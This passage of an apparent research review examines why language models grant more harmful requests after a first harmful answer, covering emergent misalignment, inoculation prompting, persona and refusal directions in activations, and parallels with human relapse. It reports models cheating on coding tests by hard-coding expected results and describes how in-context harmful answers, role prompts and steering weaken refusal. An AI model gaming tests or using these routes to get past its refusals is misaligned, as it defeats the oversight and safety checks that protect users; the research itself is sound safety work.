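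The same model had written the argument in both conditions, so real authorship cannot explain the difference. But the comparison was with an anonymous argument, and an argument with a named source may seem more credible than one without. A note crediting the argument to another capable model might therefore have had the same effect. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested judgement rather than compliance, and found that models tend to judge the same action more leniently when it appears in their own turn than in a user's.

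The user's words matter too, as Nam and colleagues found for wrong answers and Cummins and colleagues found for essays about Putin. Harmful text will therefore most likely have some effect whoever says it and, in some models, a larger effect when the assistant says it. The strict continuation account cannot explain why the effect would be larger for the assistant's words, and character inference does not obviously explain why the user's words would have an effect at all.

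### Whether a breach spreads to other subjects

Both the continuation and the character-inference accounts predict that a model that has helped with one forbidden request will be more likely to help with a similar one than with a very different one. The continuation account predicts this because similar requests share wording and format, and the character-inference account predicts it because people who do one of two similar things often do the other.

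An example with invented numbers shows how the second kind of gradient arises. The model starts with a 97% probability that the assistant is scrupulous, a 2% probability that it is dishonest, and a 1% probability that it has no scruples. A scrupulous assistant grants any harmful request 2% of the time. A dishonest one grants requests for help with forgery or fraud 80% of the time, but requests for help with cruelty to animals only 2% of the time. One without scruples grants any request 90% of the time. A single answer that helps with forgery then raises the chance of help with fraud from 4% to 48%, and the chance of help with cruelty from 3% to 20%.

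Finding that compliance spreads mostly to similar subjects would therefore not show which account is right. To separate them, a test has to vary the wording of requests independently of what helping would suggest about the assistant's character. For example, requests for help opening the lock on your own front door and the lock on a neighbour's are worded almost identically, but helping with them suggests different kinds of assistant. Requests for help faking a prescription and hiding income from the tax office share little vocabulary, but helping with them suggests the same kind of dishonesty.

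The clearest cases of harmful behavior spreading to unrelated subjects come from training. Besides the insecure code, Marks and colleagues mention models that learned to answer medical questions wrongly and then behaved harmfully in unrelated contexts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that the training examples need not be harmful. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it then gave misaligned answers to other questions. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

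To explain this by character, we would have to say why someone with strange taste in music is more likely to be malicious. The link is much less obvious than it is for someone who plants security holes. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malign intent even in these examples. That is possible, since someone who gives a perverse answer every time may be trying to annoy people, but probably nobody predicted it.

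The same study also shows that spread does not require a character. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it then used Spanish and capitals for unrelated questions as well. A breach could spread the same way. A model that helps with a forgery and then with cruelty to animals has granted a request both times, so its readiness to help may simply have carried over from one subject to the other.

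The evidence for character inference would be stronger if a breach changed behaviour of a different kind, for example if helping with a forgery made the assistant more likely to lie in answer to a harmless question. Training on insecure code had this kind of effect.

The earlier experiment that induced historical personas from facts about a person's life is some evidence that models make inferences from one subject to another within a conversation. But a single harmful answer is a much vaguer clue than such facts, which can identify a particular person.

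### Whether an authorised breach counts for less

A harmful answer is weaker evidence about an assistant's character if the assistant had a good reason to give it. For example, a scrupulous assistant could write insecure code for a company that teaches programmers about security. On the character-inference account, such an authorised breach should raise later compliance only a little. The strict continuation account predicts the usual rise, because the harmful text is the same. The own-act account probably also predicts a smaller rise than usual, if a model, like a person, draws weaker conclusions about itself from what others told it to do.

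Researchers have tested this idea in training with a method called inoculation prompting. It is useful when training examples teach something valuable along with a bad habit. The developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to each example, trains the model on these modified examples, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this in four settings. In one, they trained a base model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the result a visible test expected. When the added instruction asked for code that would pass the visible test and fail on other inputs, the trained model later wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than a copy trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, it did better than before training. Unrelated instructions,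 such as one not to write any code in C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

The other settings involved restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern, flattery of users in mathematics problems, and abusive replies on Reddit. The method was sensitive to wording. In the mathematics setting, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" that way.

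Tan and colleagues, who developed the method independently, used it to keep training on insecure code from making a model generally malicious. They added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. When they then tested the model without the prompt, it gave far fewer misaligned answers. The same prompt worked for examples of cheating and for the unpopular tastes. For the insecure code, they also tried a more specific prompt, telling the model that its code often contained a subtle error. This worked too, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not.

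Yet the inoculated models kept the narrow behaviour they had learned, such as writing insecure code, even without the prompt. Inoculation had only stopped it from spreading to other behaviour. If conversations work the same way, compliance after a breach may have more than one explanation. A model might repeat the same kind of harmful answer out of habit, while the effect on unrelated behaviour depends on what the reason for the first answer suggests about the speaker.

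According to Marks and colleagues, inoculation works because it changes what each example implies about the Assistant. If the user has asked for insecure code, the Assistant is only following instructions by writing it. Tan and colleagues also suggest that the instruction explains away the apparent malice, but they favour a simpler mechanism, in which the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising and so leaves the model less to learn. This explanation need not involve a speaker, because training changes a model less wherever it already expects the next token.

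Tan and colleagues tested this by teaching a smaller model that an assistant called Bob answers in Spanish and one called Alice answers in capitals. They then trained it on answers that were both in Spanish and in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" suppressed the Spanish about as well as a direct statement that the model speaks Spanish, but "You are Alice" suppressed the capitals less well. At least for Bob, the effect depended on what the prompt led the model to expect.

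Wichers and colleagues report further support. The instructions that most strongly brought out the bad behaviour before training generally gave the best protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. The exception was the Qwen 2 base model. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, yet they still protected it. In another model, an example of cheating placed in the prompt also brought out no cheating beforehand but protected well. If these prompts did not make cheating more likely, they should not have made the examples less surprising. (They may have raised the probability by too little to show up in the model's actual answers.)

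Authorisation also does not make the training examples harmless. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt still gave misaligned answers under other system prompts, including a benign one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a similar risk, that restoring the original instruction or a close paraphrase can reactivate the bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues themselves brought it back with a short, non-malicious system prompt about writing code, which they had not used in training. The models seem to have learned to behave maliciously in certain contexts, and to treat a fairly wide range of prompts as such contexts.

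The result could reverse in a conversation, because the message that authorised the breach stays in the context, whereas in training the developer removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. If a user says that a security course needs examples of insecure code, the next request may appear to fall under the same authorisation. The assistant could then comply more after an authorised breach than after an unauthorised one, even though the authorised breach reveals less about the assistant.

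The essay experiment by Lehr and colleagues partly tests whether the reason for an act matters within a conversation, because an order gives the model a reason to write the essay that is unrelated to its opinions. Ordering the essay weakened its effect but left most of it in place. Ordering a harmful answer might also weaken that answer's effect without removing most of it.

### Inferring permission instead of character

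The example of the security course suggests another explanation, which we can call the *permission account*. The model may infer what is allowed in the conversation, or what the user wants, without inferring anything about who is answering. This account differs from character inference only in what the model is uncertain about, so the same formula applies if *k* stands for a possible set of rules and wishes instead of a kind of assistant. A harmful answer that the user accepts then makes permissive rules more probable. The examples with invented numbers would all give the same results, and the S-shaped curves that Bigelow and colleagues fitted would also be the same.

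Inoculation prompting fits the permission account at least as well as it fits character inference. The instruction permits the bad behaviour, and the permission ends when the developer removes the instruction. The account readily explains the results of *Conditional misalignment*, because a prompt that resembles the old instruction could seem to renew the permission. It also explains why text from the user can have an effect, since a user's message is better evidence of what the user wants than of what the assistant is like.

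Jordan's experiments can also be made to fit. When Opus 5 refused a large request, the refusal may have shown where its limit was, and the smaller request that followed was within that limit. But Gemini 3.1 Pro complied much less often after refusing a larger request than when the smaller one came first, so the same reasoning would work only if each model had a different limit.

The permission account is less able to explain harm that nobody requested. A model trained to write insecure code might infer that its users want insecure code, but this does not explain why it would express a wish to harm humans when asked an ordinary question. Character inference explains this better, because the sort of person who might write such code might also have that wish. The permission account also explains little about the results on the exam questions used by Nikeghbal and colleagues, where the user presumably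 wanted the right answer with or without the note about authorship.

A defender of the permission account could reply that the model infers that its users want hostile answers in general, but this would make the account as flexible as character inference. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked for it, and one of the two also became more likely to follow other kinds of harmful instructions. This result doesn't favor either account, because the models may have learned that requests count as permission or that the Assistant is an obedient character.

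The user's reaction to the breach separates the two accounts most clearly. One user might thank the assistant for a harmful answer, while another might protest that it should never have given one. The assistant's answer is the same in both cases, so it is the same evidence about the assistant, but the reactions show that the users want opposite things. If a protest brought compliance back to its original level and thanks did not, this would suggest that much of the effect comes from the model inferring that it has the user's permission.

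### Whether an inferred character would last

In a stronger form of the character-inference account, the character locks in. Once the model has inferred that the assistant is unscrupulous, it writes unscrupulous answers, which confirm the inference. *Persistent Personas?* provides indirect evidence against this. The experimenters used system prompts to have seven models play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and continued each dialogue for more than 100 exchanges. They asked the model the same sets of test questions at ten points in each dialogue.

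At the start, models playing a character were more likely to answer unsafe questions than the same models without one. As the dialogue continued, their refusal rate rose towards that of the models without a character. Their answers to a personality questionnaire also moved towards their usual scores, and a count of the word patterns that distinguished the characters' answers from ordinary ones fell by 41%. The models drifted out of character faster when users asked for things like recipes and travel plans than when users interviewed the character about its life.

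Simple character inference predicts that the persona should strengthen over a long dialogue, because dozens of answers in Lestat's voice should be overwhelming evidence that Lestat is speaking. Plain copying wrongly predicts the same, because the transcript is full of text to copy. *Persistent Personas?* suggests that the growing dialogue dilutes the description of the character, and the model's default tendencies return. A Bayesian might add that a shortbread recipe reveals little about who is speaking, and that each slip into the default voice is evidence for the ordinary Assistant. This would explain why the persona faded faster during practical tasks, but not why the slips began.

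If a persona fades despite a full description and so much practice, a character inferred from one harmful answer is unlikely to be permanent. In the earlier table, one breach raised the probability of a complying assistant from 1% to 31%. Under strict Bayesian reasoning, it would stay at 31% through any number of harmless exchanges that all assistants handle alike. If the breach's contribution to the log odds instead shrank by a fifth with each later exchange, the probability would fall to about 3% after five exchanges and 1.5% after ten.

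The comparison with breaches is loose. The dialogues did not include a breach, the personas came from a system prompt rather than from anything the assistant had done, and the users made no harmful requests between the tests. By contrast, answers became less safe under the sustained pressure that Salmani and Lewis applied. A bad character might last as long as new harmful answers renew it, and fade once the conversation turns to something else.

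Larger models also maintained their personas better than smaller ones, although even the largest lost some of the character over time. An inferred character might therefore last longer in more capable models. Rapid fading would not favour the continuation account, because a model that copies mostly from recent text would also be less affected by an old breach than by a new one.

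## Whether persona representations inside the model carry the effect

According to the character-inference account, a harmful answer changes the model's internal representation of the speaker, and this change makes another harmful answer more likely. Researchers can't establish this from behaviour alone, but if they have access to the model's parameters, they can also record and alter its computations as it processes a conversation.

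### Reading a direction and changing it

At each layer, a model represents every token with several thousand numbers, called activations. Together they give a point in a space with one dimension per activation, and a trait such as cruelty may correspond to a direction in that space. Researchers usually find the direction as Bigelow and colleagues did, by taking the average activations with the trait and subtracting the average without it.

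Let *h* be the activations at some token and *v* the direction, scaled to length one. Then:

- ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, the dot product, is the reading. It measures how far the activations lie along the direction.
- *h* + *αv* is the result of steering with strength *α*.
- *h* − ⟨*h*, *v*⟩*v* is the result of removing the direction. The reading becomes zero, and everything at right angles to the direction stays the same.

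Suppose the reading for cruelty rises after a breach and the model then complies more often. The two changes are correlated, but the harmful text might have caused each of them separately, with the reading playing no part in the answer. The character-inference account requires *mediation*, meaning that the breach affects the next answer by way of the state. To measure mediation, an experimenter leaves the breach in the transcript, holds the state at the value it would have had without the breach, and calculates

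mediated share = (full rise − rise with the state held) / full rise.

In an invented example, a breach raises compliance from 5% to 35%, but only to 15% when the experimenter holds the state fixed. The state then accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points, or two thirds of the increase.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* calculates a ratio of this kind for a different behaviour, how far a model favours the correct answer over one the user suggests. Cancelling the whole change that steering had made to the activations at a middle layer removed essentially all of the effect. But that change included everything the steering had done up to that layer, so the test does not show which part of it produced the effect. To test whether persona representations carry the effect of a breach, an experimenter would have to cancel only the part of the change that represents the speaker.

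Steering alone does not establish that persona representations mediate the effect. If steering a model towards cruelty makes it comply, then changing its persona representation is enough to cause compliance, but a first harmful answer may cause compliance in some other way.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main ways a model's personas differ. They had three open-weight models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the answers in which it had taken on the role. In all three models, the roles varied most along a dimension running from fantastical figures such as bards and ghosts to sober ones such as consultants and reviewers. The ordinary Assistant lay close to the sober extreme. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the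 Assistant Axis as the average activation for the ordinary Assistant minus the average for the roles.

When Lu and colleagues steered the models away from the Assistant end of this axis, they became more willing to claim another identity. A Qwen model asked to act as an economist said it had been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant end made harmful answers much less common when a prompt told the model to play a character likely to give them. Without steering, such prompts produced harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. The axis also seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues took it from two chat models and steered the corresponding base models along it, the base models more often described themselves as something like a therapist or a consultant.

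Models also move along the axis in conversations that are not attacks. In dialogues of up to 15 turns with simulated users, the models stayed near the Assistant end when the conversation was about coding or writing. They drifted away from it when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed them to describe their inner workings. The content of the latest user message predicted a model's position fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction) but predicted little of the change since its previous answer (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before. If this also holds after a first harmful answer, a shift in persona would last only as long as the user's messages sustained it.

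One of their experiments resembles a test of post-breach compliance. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 different first turns, and followed each, in separate runs, with 440 harmful questions. The farther the first answer lay from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in the rate of harmful answers. First answers at the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Farther out, the rate depended heavily on the role. For example, the demon gave harmful answers more often than the angel, although the two lie at similar distances from the Assistant.

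Distance from the Assistant is therefore not itself a harmful trait, but Lu and colleagues suggest that leaving the Assistant persona allows a model to take on harmful traits. A first harmful answer might do the same without determining which traits replace the usual ones.

The link between position and harmful answers is still only a correlation. The instruction to play a demon was still in the context when the harmful question arrived, and could have caused both the position and the harmful answer. The first answer was also harmless, so this does not test the effect of a first harmful answer.

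Lu and colleagues then intervened by setting a minimum for the reading, near its typical value for the ordinary Assistant, and correcting the activations whenever the reading fell below it:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where *τ* is the minimum. If *τ* is 5 and the reading is 3, the rule adds two units of *v*, and if the reading is 6, it changes nothing. With this rule in force at 8 layers of a Qwen model and 16 of a Llama model, harmful answers to the role-playing prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall cost on tests of knowledge, mathematics and other abilities.

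This is good evidence that position on the axis affects harmful compliance, but weaker evidence that the prompts worked by moving the model along the axis. Pushing the model towards the Assistant might suppress harmful answers even if the prompts had caused them in some other way.

In one case study, Qwen 3 32B played a dealer in inside information and consistently answered unethical questions. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, and the model's activations returned to the ordinary Assistant's range on the axis. At the next harmful request, the model refused in half of the reruns, although its earlier harmful answers were still in the context. Its compliance therefore fell as its activations moved back toward the Assistant's. But this was a single conversation, and the refusals could also fit a model that mostly copies recent text, since the most recent answers were harmless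 explanations.

### Traits and preferences

An angel and a demon can be equally far from the Assistant, so a direction for a particular trait should be more informative than the axis. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) derives such directions using only a description of each trait in words. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reading along a trait's direction at the last token of a prompt predicts how strongly the answer will show that trait. After a breach, the prompt includes the harmful answer, so this method could reveal whether the model has moved towards cruelty or dishonesty before it writes anything more, though the prediction would still be a correlation.

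Compliance can also rise without any sign of a worse character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered two models a choice between two tasks and found a direction that predicted which tasks they preferred. Steering one of the models, Gemma-3-27B, along this direction raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Yet in open-ended conversation, the same steering did not make the Assistant measurably more evil, though it did make a model playing an evil character more evil. A first harmful answer might similarly raise the value the model places on harmful tasks without changing the rest of the Assistant's character. Steering the larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, had no comparable effect, so the finding may not hold for other models.

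Gilg and colleagues also tested whether readings along this direction change with the persona. They put prewritten answers into the assistant's turn, harmful ones for 500 harmful requests and harmless ones for matching harmless requests. Gemma's average reading was 4.52 points lower for the harmful answers when it was the ordinary Assistant, but 1.15 points higher for them when it was instructed to play an evil character. The same measure built on a separate text-encoding model did not reverse, which suggests that the wording alone does not explain Gemma's reversal.

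An ordinary Assistant with a harmful answer already in its turn is in much the same position as a model that has just given one itself. Gemma's low readings in this case suggest that one inserted harmful answer does not give the Assistant an evil character's preferences. But Gilg and colleagues could have missed a smaller shift, because they did not follow the answer with a second harmful request.

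### What harmful training changes inside a model

The best evidence that persona representations can cause harmful behaviour comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, where training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave broadly.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction and only a few active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after training and steered the original model along each. Steering along one of the most effective, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original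 GPT-4o misaligned. Steering the models trained on bad advice away from it suppressed their misalignment.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Training on harmful advice strengthened features connected with jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened others connected with refusal, safety and the assistant's identity. Steering along a single feature made Gemma 3 give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful training.

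The same experiments show why a reading is weak evidence. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 promising features for each model, and only a fifth of them caused misalignment when steered. How much a feature changed during training did not predict how strong its effect was. In two of the models, the features best at causing misalignment also did not consistently remove it from the badly trained versions.

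*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) comes closer to testing mediation. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same response twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations came from the description. Before any harmful training, Nadaf collected these differences in four subjects and extracted a small set of persona directions from them.

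Removing these persona directions throughout the harmful training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing them during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the examples. The model may have needed them to learn from those examples at all, in which case the result does not show that they carry the misbehaviour from one subject to others. Nadaf also tested only one model.

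Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that a shift towards a darker persona only partly explains the effect, because harmful training also damages the model's ability to represent distinct personas. They had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different characters. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before further training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers as the same character also varied more when a question was repeated, although much of this instability appeared after training on secure code too. In a Qwen model trained on insecure code, the activations for different characters varied along fewer dimensions.

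If a first harmful answer had a similar effect, the model might maintain the Assistant persona less firmly without inferring any particular new one. Its next answers would then be more erratic, including those to harmless requests. But Costa and Vicente studied training, and a single answer in the context may not do the same damage.

### From training to a single conversation

Harmful training can permanently strengthen a persona feature, but after a harmful answer in a conversation, the model has to compute any shift in persona from the transcript each time it runs. A feature that explains the effects of harmful training might therefore change very little after one harmful answer.

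Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether harmful examples in the context also have broad effects. They gave models eight answers containing risky advice on finance or extreme sports, then asked questions mostly about other topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when the advice appeared as documents to consult, and about 30 percentage points more often when it appeared as examples of an assistant's responses. Several other leading and open-weight models showed no such difference.

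This seems to favour character inference, at least for Gemini, since a document reveals little about the assistant. But whether the prompt asked Gemini to continue the pattern mattered more than who had supposedly given the answers. When the prompt contained a record of an assistant giving eight harmful answers, 3.9% of Gemini's answers on other subjects were misaligned. That rose to 52.3% when the prompt also asked it to keep to the same style and attitude. When the harmful answers appeared in a document instead, the same request raised the rate from zero to 68.0%.

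The permission account can easily explain this, because a user who asks the model to continue in the same style is making clear what they want. But the finding counts less against character inference than it may appear to, because Liu and colleagues measured misbehaviour on questions that mostly did not ask for anything harmful, while post-breach compliance requires only that the model grant another harmful request. They also did not examine the models' activations, so their results don't show whether any persona representation had changed.

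### Whether a breach weakens refusal directly

A first harmful answer could also raise compliance by weakening the mechanism that makes the model refuse, without changing any representation of the speaker. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to one direction in the activations, which they found by subtracting the average activations at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones. Removing this direction makes a model refuse less, and adding it makes the model refuse more. If a harmful answer in the context lowered activation along this direction, the model would comply more often.

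Later work separates refusing a request from recognising that it is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that steering harmless requests along a harmfulness direction generally produced refusals less often than steering them along a refusal direction. A model can therefore recognise a request as harmful and still comply. Something similar may happen in long attacks. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harmfulness became easier to detect in the activations as the conversation went on, while an attack's success was correlated with changes in partly distinct representations related to refusal. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that harmful responses became easier to recognise as they grew longer. A model that keeps complying after a first harmful answer can therefore probably still recognise harm.

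Refusal may not depend on a single direction, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several, some connected with safety and content rules and others with requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. In models that reason before answering, the written reasoning also affects refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that steering worked less well when the reasoning stayed fixed than when the model could rewrite it while being steered. In such models, a breach might change both the activations and the reasoning about the next request, in which case a measurement along one direction would miss part of its effect.

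A change of persona could also explain why refusal weakens. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered two small models towards a compliant persona. The steering cut Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, though more than half of its answers were then too garbled or incomplete to count as real compliance. Adding the refusal direction at an early layer raised the refusal rate only to 2.6%, but adding it at two late layers raised it to 65.5%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal, but the persona keeps it from reaching the answer.

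In their main test of mediation, removing the persona direction brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. But they removed the direction at layer 20, where they had also added it, so this largely undid their steering. Removing it two layers later is a somewhat better test, and it brought the rate back to 85.9%. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering lowered the rate from 69.0% to 31.9%, and removing the direction at the later layer raised it to 75.7%.

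The direction may also represent willingness to comply more than a kind of character, since Zhong and Li derived it from instructions to be compliant. It also pointed slightly away from refusal (the cosine was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where 0 would mean no overlap and −1 exact opposition). Strong steering along such a direction directly weakens the refusal signal somewhat, which makes it harder to tell how much of the effect comes from the persona.

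None of these studies measures how much of the rise in compliance after a breach passes through a persona representation. Lu and colleagues recorded activations before a harmful request, but the first answer was not a breach. Liu and colleagues supplied earlier harmful answers but recorded no activations, and Zhong and Li removed a persona that they had added themselves. An experiment that holds the persona representation steady after a breach could measure this, but only if the direction used to represent the persona in the model's activations still represents it at that point in the conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), steering along the same direction changed a model's answers to questions about chakras in opposite ways, depending on whether a conversation on the subject came first. An experimenter who finds a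 persona direction in fresh conversations may therefore hold the wrong thing steady after a breach.

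## How close the resemblance to human lapse and relapse is

If researchers held a model's representation of the speaker steady after a first harmful answer and found that compliance no longer rose, the model would resemble a person who relapses because a lapse has changed how they see themselves. How much that resemblance means depends on whether people do relapse for this reason, which psychologists have disputed for some forty years.

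### The abstinence violation effect

Researchers on addiction distinguish a lapse, which is a single breach of a resolution, from a relapse, which is a return to the old pattern. In 1985 the psychologists Alan Marlatt and Judith Gordon proposed a sequence that leads from one to the other:

1. A person resolves to abstain and comes to see themselves as an abstainer.
2. In a tempting situation, they smoke, drink or eat what they had given up.
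3. They look for the cause. The dangerous explanation is internal (the fault is in me, not in the situation), stable (it will still be there next time) and global (it affects the rest of my life as well).
4. The clash between what they did and who they thought they were brings guilt, and they lose confidence that they can resist.
5. They expect to fail again, or use the drug to escape the guilt, and the next lapse comes more easily.

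*Relapse Prevention*, an overview of Marlatt's work, gives an example of the dangerous explanation for a lapse: "I have no willpower and will never be able to stop drinking". Someone who blames the lapse on a particular party, or on having no plan for it, should find it easier to recover. Marlatt and Witkiewitz (2005), in *Relapse Prevention for Alcohol and Drug Problems*, add that a lapse is more dangerous if the person thinks its cause is beyond their control, citing studies of drinkers, smokers, dieters and marijuana users.

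Each property of the dangerous explanation has a counterpart in a language model. If a breach leads to an internal explanation, a breach that the user authorised should have less effect. If the explanation is stable, the effect should last beyond the next few exchanges. If it is global, the effect should spread to other subjects.

### What smokers write down after a lapse

The early evidence relied on memory. Curry, Marlatt and Gordon (1987) asked smokers to name the main cause of a slip and rate on seven-point scales how internal, stable and global it was. Those who had relapsed gave higher ratings on all three. Kirchner (2008), in *Relapse Dynamics During Smoking Cessation*, objects that people in such studies already know how their attempt ended. Someone back to twenty cigarettes a day has good reason to decide that the first one showed weakness, and may then remember having thought so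 at the time.

To avoid this problem, Shiffman, Hickcox and colleagues (*The Abstinence Violation Effect Following Smoking Lapses and Temptations*, 1997) had people record their reactions within minutes on palm-top computers. After a first lapse, 105 smokers felt worse, guilty, discouraged and less confident. So the reaction is real, and *A systematic review of ecological momentary assessment studies of appetite and affect* describes similar diary results for dieters. But the smokers' reactions were no stronger when they had smoked more or abstained for longer. The cause they blamed for the lapse also made little difference, except that they felt worse and guiltier when they thought it was more controllable.

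That exception fits the theory poorly, because controllable causes are supposed to be safer. A smoker who thinks "I could have left the room" may feel very guilty but still have a reason to try again, while one who thinks "I'm an addict" may feel less guilt and less hope. Under the theory, guilt and hopelessness should occur together, but they may have different effects.

Kirchner's own study followed smokers through repeated lapses. Of 305 who had managed at least a day without smoking, 203 lapsed in the following weeks. He analysed up to 20 lapses per person, 1,834 in all. After many of these lapses, participants had entered ratings from 0 to 10 in electronic diaries. Each extra point of confidence after the first lapse went with a 7% lower rate of later lapses, which is the direction Marlatt and Gordon had predicted. Each extra point on "feel like giving up" went with a 6% higher rate.

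Guilt and self-blame were both associated with slower lapsing. When guilt rose by a point from one lapse to the next, the rate of further lapses was 4% lower. The association with self-blame grew stronger as lapses accumulated. Perhaps people who still blame themselves still care about stopping.

No reaction to the first lapse predicted relapse itself, which Kirchner defined as smoking five cigarettes a day for three days in a row. However, only 28 of his participants relapsed by this definition, so he could easily have missed a moderate effect. An earlier diary study that he reviews also found no link between reactions to the first lapse and relapse, although people who felt like giving up on quitting after their first lapse had a second one sooner.

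Smokers' rate of lapsing also rose by 23% with each of the first five lapses. After the tenth it hardly changed, and average confidence stopped falling at about the same point. This pattern would fit smokers inferring from their lapses that they can't resist, since once convinced they would learn little from further lapses. But the same flattening could occur simply because they were settling into a regular pattern of smoking.

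The loss of confidence is therefore the best-supported part of the sequence, but it may predict relapse without causing it. Smokers who notice a strong craving may report low confidence and then smoke because of the craving. Similarly, readings along a persona direction in a language model may predict further compliance without identifying its cause.

Treatment provides a partial test, because therapists can try to change how people explain a lapse. Relapse prevention teaches clients to treat a lapse as a mistake to learn from. Marlatt and Witkiewitz report a meta-analysis of 26 studies with 9,504 participants, in which the treatment reduced substance use, with better results for alcohol than for smoking. But the treatment also teaches people to recognise and cope with tempting situations, so these results don't show that a change in self-blame caused the reduction.

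### Milkshakes in the laboratory and at home

Herman and Mack (1975) had people drink zero, one or two milkshakes and then taste three flavours of ice cream, eating as much as they liked. Those who weren't dieting ate less ice cream after a milkshake, while chronic dieters ate more. This was a very large effect (2.5 standard deviations). Psychologists call it the what-the-hell effect, in which dieters reason that today's diet is already ruined, so they may as well eat and start again tomorrow. In the laboratory, dieters also eat more when they merely believe they have broken their diet, so the milkshake's effect on the body can't be the whole explanation.

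This differs from the sequence that Marlatt and Gordon proposed. If overeating depended on dieters blaming their own character, the milkshake should have had little effect, because the experimenter had told them to drink it. A dieter who gives up on the diet for the day has decided that the rule no longer applies, and may not think any less of themselves. In the permission account, a language model may similarly infer from one accepted harmful answer that the usual rule no longer holds in the conversation.

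Tomiyama, Moskovich and colleagues (2009), in *Consumption After a Diet Violation*, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory and did not find it. In their first study, 118 female students reported about once an hour for two days whether they had eaten, how many servings they ate and whether they had broken their diet. They reported 567 violations. The odds of eating in the next hour were almost the same after a violation as at other times (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.41), even among the most restrained eaters.

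In the second study, 89 students who scored at or above the median for dietary restraint recorded their food for eight days. On the seventh day, 50 of them drank a milkshake in what they thought was a separate experiment on taste and memory. These students averaged 1,410 kilocalories that day, including the milkshake, and 1,497 on their other days. The students who had no milkshake averaged 1,400 on the seventh day. The milkshake drinkers apparently ate less at other times that day to make up for it.

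The milkshake study was large enough to detect an effect close to the size of Herman and Mack's. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, but it could have missed one of 0.42, the smallest of the earlier laboratory effects that Tomiyama and colleagues cite. Another limitation is that the students estimated their own portions. Even so, neither study supports the common belief that breaking one rule leads a dieter to overeat for the rest of the day.

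Tomiyama and colleagues suggest that the laboratory makes restraint unusually difficult. Dieters get the ice cream straight after the milkshake and have to taste it, whereas at home they could put it back in the freezer. A conversation in which the model has already given a harmful answer is closer to the laboratory, because the user can immediately send another harmful request. The model can refuse that request but can't avoid receiving it.

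### A lapse as evidence about willpower

Bem's self-perception theory explains how an act could change someone's view of themselves without making them feel guilty. Bem argued that when people have no clear inner sense of their own attitude, they infer it as a stranger would, from what they did and the circumstances. Someone who has walked to work every day this month may conclude that they like walking, unless the buses were on strike.

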